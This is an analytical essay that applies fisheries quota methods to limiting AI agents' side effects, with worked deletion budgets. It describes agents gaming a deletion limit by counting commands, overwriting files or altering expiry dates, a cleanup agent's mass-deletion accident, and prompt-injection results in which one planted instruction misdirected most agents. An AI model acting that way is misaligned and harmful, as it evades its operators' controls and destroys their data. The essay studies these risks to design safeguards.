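Even with correct prices, the budget allowed only 14% of the orders that agents proposed during the alert. Some of the other 86% were probably good purchases, but the basic rule can't pick out the best ones because it accepts any order that fits within the remaining budget when it arrives. Once the budget was gone, routine orders also had to wait until the next day.

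Equal shares would not help, since each agent would have only $5,000, less than the charge for one typical order.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several remedies. Letting a person approve up to 50 refused orders a day brought the share of orders that went through after the alert back to 93%, but added $75,000 of loss. The average loss was otherwise about $120,000, so the total would still be within the tolerance. But the simulation doesn't count approved losses as overruns, so the success rate also depends on how carefully that person decides. In another test, one workflow used up the shared budget and the other completed only 48% of its work. Capping each workflow at 60% of the budget raised this to 89%.

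A daily refill also helps patient attackers. When they spread a campaign over three periods, 72% of it went through. A single account for all three periods, with a limit of 1.5 times the tolerance, either stopped ordinary work or made no difference. A shorter period therefore limits rushes but makes slow campaigns easier.

### Evidence that agents act alike

The case for a shared budget is strongest if agents tend to do the same thing at the same time. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. They sorted actions that affect the outside world into paying, refunding, deleting, updating, sending and creating. These actions made up 22% of the agents' tool calls.

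In the first benchmark, τ-bench, agents handle customer requests. The researchers treated repeated runs of the same task as a group of agents and found far more agreement than chance would produce. This is weak evidence, because agents given the same refund request ought to do the same thing.

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, is more informative. It plants a malicious instruction in material that agents read while they work on different tasks. Among runs with the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same kind of outside action, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. Some of the matches may be coincidences, since there were only six kinds of action. But the result makes it plausible that one document with a planted instruction could misdirect most of a company's agents.

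Neither benchmark measures money lost or recovered. The traces support the assumption that agents act together, but don't show whether recovery gets worse when they do. That worsening caused the overruns in 59% of runs.

### Pricing one action at a time

Other proposals start with individual actions. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging each action for the risk it adds compared with a safe alternative that the contract fixes in advance. For deleting a database table, the alternative is to record the proposed deletion without carrying it out. If the charge exceeds the remaining budget, the program takes the safe alternative or asks a person.

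Chen's design also prevents two agents on the same account from spending the same balance, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler are not quite fair in classing it as a control on one agent's run. Their description does fit the experiments, which never put a whole fleet on one account.

The companion paper *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves that an agent cannot lower its charges by splitting an action, provided that the pieces fall within one account and the price depends only on the running total. If Φ(E) is the price of a total exposure E, the charge for each piece is the increase in Φ it causes. The intermediate values cancel when the charges are added up, so the total charge for any route from E₀ to E₁ is Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀).

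In one of Chen's tests, the first $50 given to a customer used no budget and each further dollar used 1.5 units. A $500 refund would then use 1.5 × 450 = 675 units. Ten $50 coupons would use the same amount, because the first uses none and the other nine use 75 each. With a budget of 500 units, the program would block the refund but could still allow seven coupons if it checked them one by one, so Chen has it calculate the total for all the coupons before allowing any.

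The proof does not cover splitting across accounts. Chen's rule uses a separate account for each customer, so a thousand agents that each gave a $50 coupon to a different customer would hand out $50,000 without a charge to any account. Only an account at the owner's level would include the full amount.

Chen also offers a stricter guarantee, in which the chances of each action losing more than its charge must add up to no more than an overall limit. With 32 orders and a limit of 5%, each order may have only a 0.16% chance of doing so. In the purchasing example, this raises the charge from 52% to about 74% of an order's value, so the budget covers 22 typical orders instead of 32. The stricter guarantee holds even if losses are not independent, but every charge must still be right for the conditions at the time, so an unnoticed fall in recovery would break this guarantee too.

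Chen tested the charges with three language models on two database tasks. With a budget of 500 units, the program prevented all the loss in all 30 runs. But the charge for deleting a table was about 6,359 units, so this budget amounted to a ban on deletion. In one task, agents had to clear out a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted it in all five runs and the third did so in two. For a single large action, this kind of budget does little more than allow or block it.

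### Insurance and common failures

Insurance compensates people after a loss instead of blocking the action. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a third party holds a customer's fee in escrow until the agent has done the work. If the agent must handle the customer's money, an underwriter can insure that money for a premium and require the agent's provider to put up collateral. In the paper's example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars, with a premium of 20 cents and collateral of $1. The underwriter repays a covered loss up to an agreed limit.

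Insuring each job protects its customer but does not limit the total payout. If fifty insured agents make the same mistake, the underwriter owes fifty payments.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, distinguish paying for losses from preventing them. In their simulations, checks before risky actions reduced the worst losses, but more accurate premiums did not, because a premium only changes who pays. On 1,000 records of real coding agents, selective checks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. These checks reviewed 18.8% of the jobs, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave similar protection. The dollar figures for losses come from scenarios based on public incidents, because insurers have no claims history for AI agents.

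Selling more policies does not protect an insurer against a failure that hits every customer at once. Suppose it covers 10,000 jobs with an average loss of $100, and there is a 1% chance that a faulty model update raises the average to $10,000. The insurer usually pays $1 million, but after a bad update it pays $100 million. If it covers twice as many jobs, both figures double. Xu and colleagues conclude that insuring against such failures requires limits on cover, reinsurance or public support. A company that runs its own agents has a similar problem, but it can also block actions before its agents take them.

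### An earlier irreversibility budget

Before the purchasing example, *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) used the term "irreversibility budget" in a proposal for controlling military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (completely irreversible, such as transmitting permission to fire a weapon). When the running total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask for permission to continue.

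Sahoo also gives groups of agents a common limit. In an invented mission, each of eight surveillance drones has a budget of 5.0, and the group has a limit of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40.0, so the group reaches its limit when the drones have used an average of about 3.1 each. As in the purchasing example, the common limit constrains the agents more than their individual budgets do when all of them are busy.

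The scores are simpler than estimates of residual loss, but they don't account for scale. Deleting one file and deleting a whole archive could both score 1 if no copies exist. A drone with a budget of 5.0 could take five completely irreversible actions before it had to stop. The drone mission is a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, and Sahoo says the measures still need to be calibrated against experiments.

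Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that adding up scores works better for a few closely supervised agents than for a large fleet whose losses are correlated. This criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to the version of their own budget that they mainly tested, which adds up separate charges and failed because of this when recovery fell.

Both proposals also give an attacker a new target. Sahoo warns that an attacker could feed false data to the monitoring system until it restricts agents that are working properly. In the purchasing example, an attacker who could no longer steal much could still use up the budget with pointless orders, leaving the company unable to buy parts for the rest of the day.

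## A worked budget for a long-running agent

This example uses an invented company and figures to show how fisheries methods could turn a vague worry about side effects into a weekly limit on deletions. A software company with 200 engineers runs an agent that deletes computing jobs, test environments and files that nobody seems to need. Sometimes it deletes something that somebody wanted, and people spend hours recreating it.

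The company will tolerate losing 100 engineer-hours a week, or half an hour per engineer. It estimates that each deletion loses an average of 0.02 engineer-hours (72 seconds), and thinks the true average is as likely to be higher as lower. Dividing the tolerated loss by this estimate gives 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 deletions a week, which corresponds to the overfishing limit in a fishery.

### From 5,000 deletions to 965

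A limit of 5,000 has an even chance of being too high. The buffer formula from US fisheries lowers it:

allowance = 5,000 × exp(zσ)

Here σ is the log-scale error in the estimated average loss, and z depends on the accepted chance of exceeding the tolerance. With σ = 1.0 and an accepted chance of 5%, z is −1.645 and the allowance is 5,000 × 0.193 = 965.

| Setting | σ | Accepted chance | Deletions a week | Chance of exceeding 100 hours if σ is really 1.0 |
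|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | any | 50% | 5,000 | 50% |
| Cautious start | 1.0 | 5% | 965 | 5% |
| After audits that halve the error | 0.5 | 5% | 2,197 | 21% |
| US Pacific coast, well-studied stock, old value | 0.36 | 45% | 4,779 | 48% |
| US Pacific coast, well-studied stock, current value | 0.5 | 45% | 4,695 | 47% |
| US Pacific coast, less-studied stock, current value | 1.0 | 45% | 4,410 | 45% |

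With an error of 1.0, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true average lies between 0.007 and 0.054 hours. That range is wide but reasonable for a company that has only started asking people how much of their time its agent has taken.

The 5% is the chance that an agent using its whole allowance will exceed the tolerance week after week until someone corrects the estimate. It does not mean one bad week in 20, because if the true average is too high, it is too high every week.

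The third row assumes that audits halve the error. If the error comes from a small sample, halving it takes about four times as many audited deletions. If it comes from engineers not reporting lost hours, a larger sample of the same reports won't help. A company that raised its allowance to 2,197 after auditing more of those reports would have a 21% chance of exceeding its tolerance while believing the chance was 5%.

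The σ of 0.36 is the US Pacific Fishery Management Council's old value. Its *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) recommended 1.0 for stocks with less data and 2.0 for those with the least. But the last row shows that most of the gap between 965 and the American figures comes from the accepted chance. With the same error as the invented company, a US council could still allow 4,410 deletions.

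The council's ceiling for that chance is still 45%, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026). The North Pacific council allows 49%, and several other councils use 40% or less. The National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025) discusses raising the Pacific ceiling to 49.9% to make more fish available. With σ = 0.5, that ceiling would allow 4,994 deletions, leaving almost no buffer.

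A 45% chance is defensible for fish because a stock can usually recover from a slightly excessive catch, but the company has no such reason to accept it.

However, if the estimate of 0.02 hours is right, the 965 deletions under the cautious setting take up 19 hours a week, and the company forgoes more than 4,000 other deletions that it could have tolerated.

### A rule that cuts the allowance

The buffer protects against an error that the company has not yet found. A rule like those in fisheries can then respond to what it does find. Whenever a week's measured loss exceeds 50 hours, half the tolerance, the company sets

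new allowance = deletions that week × 50 ÷ hours lost that week.

Only a new audit can raise the allowance again, so a quiet week doesn't undo a cut.

| True loss per deletion | Weekly loss at 965 deletions | New allowance | Weekly loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 hours | 19 hours | 965 | 19 hours |
| 0.10 hours | 97 hours | 500 | 50 hours |
| 0.20 hours | 193 hours | 250 | 50 hours |

Setting the trigger at half the tolerance allows for incomplete records. If engineers report only half of their lost hours, the rule brings the reported loss down to 50 hours and the actual loss down to 100.

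### When audits lapse

The rule has no effect if nobody measures the losses. Suppose an audit is due every four weeks. The company could copy the whaling phase-out and cut the allowance by a fifth of its original size for each week an audit is overdue. Or it could copy the Pacific council, whose scientists increase σ by 7.5% of its starting value for each year that a stock assessment ages. The table applies that increase weekly.

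| Weeks overdue | Whaling phase-out | Growing σ, 5% accepted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 965 | 965 |
| 1 | 772 | 853 |
| 3 | 386 | 667 |
| 5 | 0 | 521 |
| 9 | 0 | 318 |

The growing σ reduces the allowance by two-thirds after nine weeks. The effect is much smaller in the fishery, where the accepted chance is 45%. For Dover sole, the acceptable catch was 7.4% below the overfishing limit in 2025, and under the council's default rules it will be 8.7% below in 2028.

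The whaling version suits the cleanup agent better, because an idle cleanup agent does little harm. The company also has to decide what counts as an audit. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's scientists recommended that a new or updated assessment reset the clock, but that adding the latest catches to an old one should not. Likewise, rerunning the company's spreadsheet with last week's number of deletions should not restore the allowance.

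### One account for every copy

Suppose the company runs five copies of the agent. If each has its own allowance of 965, together they can make 4,825 deletions a week, and the chance of exceeding 100 hours rises from 5% to 49%. The errors in the allowances don't average out, because all five were calculated from the same estimate of 0.02 hours.

A shared account restores the 5%. The five copies then share 965 deletions, or 193 each if the company divides the allowance equally. Starting a sixth copy does not increase the total.

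### A trial with the wrong loss per deletion

The company can test these rules on paper before it uses them, much as the whaling scientists tested theirs by computer. In the trial below, five copies of the agent use their whole allowance for 12 weeks. The company believes that each deletion causes a loss of 0.02 hours, but in the last column the true loss is 0.2 hours. With σ = 1.0, an error at least that large has about a 1% chance. The company learns a week's losses two weeks after the week ends, so the first cut comes in week 4. Its tolerance for the whole period is 1,200 hours.

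| Budget | Hours lost if the estimate is right | Hours lost if the true loss is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 deletions for each copy | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 965 for each copy | 1,158 | 11,580 |
| 965 for all copies together | 232 | 2,316 |
| Shared account with the cut rule | 232 | 1,029 |
| The same, but engineers report half of their losses | 232 | 1,479 |
| The same, but nobody measures losses | 232 | 2,316 |
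| Nobody measures losses, but the allowance phases out | 116 | 1,158 |

The first figure in the last column is unrealistic, because 60,000 hours is more than half the working time of 200 engineers and somebody would stop the agent long before then. The lower rows are more plausible and more useful. With the cut rule, the total loss stays under the tolerance, but the company loses 193 hours in each of the first three weeks because it doesn't yet know what is happening. Faster reporting would prevent more of that loss than a better formula.

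In the row where engineers report half of their losses, the weekly loss falls to 100 hours after the cut, but losses from the first three weeks still push the total over budget. In the last row, the phase-out halves losses when nobody is measuring them, but it also stops half of the agent's useful work if the estimate was right.

The trial assumes that every deletion costs the same, an assumption that hides the budget's most serious weakness.

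### Fisheries terms and their counterparts

| Fisheries term | Counterpart in the example | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | Deletions | Well, if the company counts items and not commands |
| Overfishing limit | 5,000 deletions | Partly, since the company chose its tolerance |
| Acceptable biological catch | 965 deletions | Well, since the formula is the same |
| Stock assessment | Audit of past deletions | Partly, since an audit measures damage and not what remains |
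| Harvest control rule | Cut when losses exceed 50 hours | Well, if somebody measures losses |
| National quotas | Separate allowances for each copy | Well, though one owner can impose a total |
| Biomass | Disruption the company can still absorb | Badly, since no survey measures it |
| Growth rate | Recovery of what the agent destroyed | Badly, since the rate is often zero |

The last row matters most. In the Schaefer model the maximum sustainable yield is rK/4, so if r is zero, the sustainable yield is zero. Engineers have new hours each week, so a weekly allowance for wasted time makes sense, but the only copy of a dataset can't be recovered once it's deleted. If one deletion in 10,000 destroys something irreplaceable, an agent making 965 deletions a week will destroy about five such things every year it runs, without exceeding its budget. The company needs a lifetime limit on such losses.

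The company also has no equivalent of a fishery's biomass estimate to show how much more loss it can absorb. It picked 100 hours because that sounded bearable, but the same loss might be trivial in a quiet week and ruinous in the week before a product launch. Some harms also can't be measured in hours. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that an operator may need separate budgets for money, data loss, availability and legal exposure when no common unit fits, which would at least avoid repeating the mistake of the blue whale unit.

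At the rate of Anthropic's cleanup accident, about 200 deletions in 90 seconds, the agent could use up its weekly allowance of 965 deletions in about seven minutes. The cut rule takes weeks to respond, so it couldn't prevent this. Spreading the allowance over a 40-hour week gives a limit of about 24 deletions an hour, so a sudden mistake would cause at most 24 deletions before an engineer had a chance to notice.

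### How agents and fishers respond to limits

Fishers change their behavior in response to quotas. On the US Pacific coast, boats need quota even for species they catch by accident, and some of those quotas are small. Saving Seafood reports that fishermen hoarded quota for such species because they feared a single very large accidental catch, which left less for others to buy. Boats in the non-whiting part of the fishery took only 20–35% of their total quota each year between 2011 and 2015. When managers cut the 2025 limits for three species by 28%, 56% and 60%, many crews avoided fishing because they might exceed the new limits, according to NOAA Fisheries.

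An agent could also respond to its limit in ways the company didn't intend. If the budget counts commands, one command that removes a folder of 500 files counts as a single deletion. The agent might also overwrite files, or change their expiry dates so that another program deletes them. An agent told to free as much storage as possible may do these things without intending to cheat, because they use less of its budget.

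A tight limit can also make each deletion more harmful. Fishers with a small quota sometimes throw back small fish to leave room for larger, more valuable ones. An agent with only 965 deletions would have a similar reason to start with the largest files, whose loss may also do the most harm. The estimate of 0.02 hours lost per deletion came from a period when the agent deleted everything it could. If choosing larger files raised that average to 0.1 hours, the weekly loss would be 97 hours instead of 19. The company should therefore audit again soon after it introduces the limit, even if nothing else has changed.

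### Published comparisons with natural resources

No published work seems to apply fishing quotas to the side effects of AI agents. The closest comparison is Gooen's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, which starts from the roughly 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people could still emit from 2023 while limiting warming to 1.5°C. Gooen proposes setting a similar total for AI risk, dividing it among sectors, organisations and systems, and letting organisations trade their shares under independent verification.

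A carbon budget is in one respect a better model than a fishing quota, because it is a cumulative total that doesn't refill each year. Gooen advises organisations to set a monthly cap, which does refill, but also to lower it by 10% a year. If an organisation did that forever, its total would never exceed ten times the first year's amount, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. The agent that destroyed five irreplaceable things in its first year would destroy no more than 50 in all, which may still be far too many.

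One of his options for dividing the total seems backwards because it gives smaller budgets to organisations with advanced safety teams, which can afford verification, and larger ones to early-stage projects that need flexibility. Fisheries law calls for more caution where people know less. In the worked example, the company that halves its error gets a larger allowance, so it has a reason to pay for audits.

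Gooen acknowledges several weaknesses in the comparison. Carbon dioxide is easier to measure than AI risk, AI changes faster, and it is often unclear whether the developer, the deployer or the user should answer for a loss. The proposal also has no worked AI budget to test it with. Gooen says in *About This Site* that he wrote the material with substantial help from Claude as an experiment in rapid technical writing, so it is better as a source of ideas than as evidence.

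Gooen's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* surveys more broadly how finance, nuclear power and other fields divide up risk, and calls verification the weakest link for AI. It also cites safety factors of 100 to 1,000 in pharmacology, which would reduce the cleanup agent's 5,000 deletions to between 50 and five. The buffer of σ = 1.0 and 5% is a safety factor of only 5.2, which is cautious for fisheries but well below the pharmacology range.

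Other work compares AI with fisheries, but for different purposes. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses Maine's lobster fishery as a model for AI institutions. Groups of fishermen from each harbour defend informal territories, first with verbal warnings and eventually by destroying gear and excluding offenders. These territories work partly because lobsters stay in one area. An agent's effects can spread from one department or company to another in seconds, so north-east Atlantic mackerel are the closer parallel.

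*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) puts agents in a simulated lake fishery, under norms adapted from the FAO's code of conduct for responsible fishing. Each round, the agents learn the fish population and the lake's carrying capacity, and receive warnings when the stock falls low. This is a fair test of whether agents will cooperate, but it gives them figures that the cleanup agent's owner cannot get. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that language models with neutral instructions usually depleted a shared resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. It cites older research showing that monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions can prevent such outcomes. This evidence supports using a shared account with an enforced cap rather than instructing agents to be considerate.

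Environmental proposals for limiting AI mostly concern what AI itself consumes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) suggests caps on the energy available to data centres and "compute budgets" for people and institutions, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts similar measures in a framework of planetary boundaries. These are resource budgets, so they might reduce emissions but would do little to limit side effects.

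### When one deletion exceeds the whole budget

Suppose the average loss really is 0.02 hours, but all of it comes from the one deletion in 100,000 that loses 2,000 hours. An agent making 965 deletions a week would do no harm for about two years on average, and then lose 20 times the weekly tolerance in a single deletion.

None of the rules above would help. An audit of 1,000 past deletions would have a 99% chance of finding no loss, so the company would probably conclude that its agent was harmless and raise the allowance. The cut rule would take effect only after the disaster. A smaller allowance would make the disaster rarer but no less severe, and it could still happen with an allowance of one deletion.

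The company could limit the chance of a disaster instead of the average loss. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives an example in which AI developers keep the risk of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. At 965 deletions a week, the cleanup agent has a 39% chance of at least one disaster a year. Lowering that to 1% would limit the agent to about 19 deletions a week, too few to be much use. The calculation also depends on the one-in-100,000 chance that a deletion causes a disaster, a figure no ordinary audit could supply.

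Fishing boats face the same problem. In November 2015 the trawler *Seeker* caught 47,000 pounds of canary rockfish, which managers still listed as overfished, in one tow. The catch exceeded the boat's quota by so much that the boat could not fish in the quota programme for all of 2016, National Fisherman reports. Another rule stopped the owner from buying enough quota to cover the deficit. The penalty did not replace the fish. A new assessment had already found that the stock had recovered, but the council could not raise its limits in the middle of a two-year cycle. If the company made its agent cover a 2,000-hour loss from future allowances, the agent would stand idle for 20 weeks and the data would still be gone.

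The North Atlantic right whale is an extreme case. US scientists calculate how many of these whales people could kill each year without preventing the population's recovery. The figures in NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale (Eubalaena glacialis)* (2024) are a cautious estimate of 367 whales, a maximum growth rate of 4% a year, which the formula halves, and a recovery factor of 0.1 for a species in such danger:

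367 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.73 whales a year.

A single North Atlantic right whale death exceeds the allowance, so there is nothing to divide among fleets. US law prohibits killing or harassing the whales, with some exceptions (Congressional Research Service, *The North Atlantic Right Whale*, 2026). The government closes areas to certain fishing gear in some seasons and requires vessels 65 feet or longer to slow to 10 knots where whales are likely to be.

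These measures have not reduced deaths to the calculated level. Between 2017 and 2025, observers documented 25 deaths from vessel strikes and fishing gear, or 2.8 a year, and people find only about a third of the whales that die. The population has grown slightly since 2020, so the protections may be helping. But the prohibition has gaps that still allow some deaths, and in January 2025 the government withdrew a plan to extend the speed limit to smaller boats.

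The company should likewise exclude its most dangerous deletions from the budget. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for tracking AI risk continuously, says an organisation must check whether a use is permitted before giving it a risk budget. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes letting communities influence an agent through the resources they give it, but only where the agent's effects are reversible. It says safety controls must take precedence where effects are catastrophic or irreversible.

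For the cleanup agent, this could mean three rules:

- The agent's credentials don't work on customer databases or backups.
- A deletion that could plausibly cost more than ten hours needs a second key, and a separate program makes that judgement.
- Everything else goes into a holding area for 30 days before it disappears.

The holding area may do the most good for the least effort, because it makes many otherwise irreversible deletions reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states formally that once an agent has taken an action that nothing can compensate for, no improvement in its planning can undo the effect. But the holding area helps only if somebody notices the file is missing within 30 days, and a company may not look for its tax records until the following year.

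The second key takes little of people's time if the program flags only a small share of deletions. At 1%, people review about ten requests a week. If the program flags nine out of ten dangerous deletions and reviewers refuse them all, the 2,000-hour disaster happens about once in 20 years instead of once in two. The company would still have to set the program's threshold with almost no disasters to learn from.
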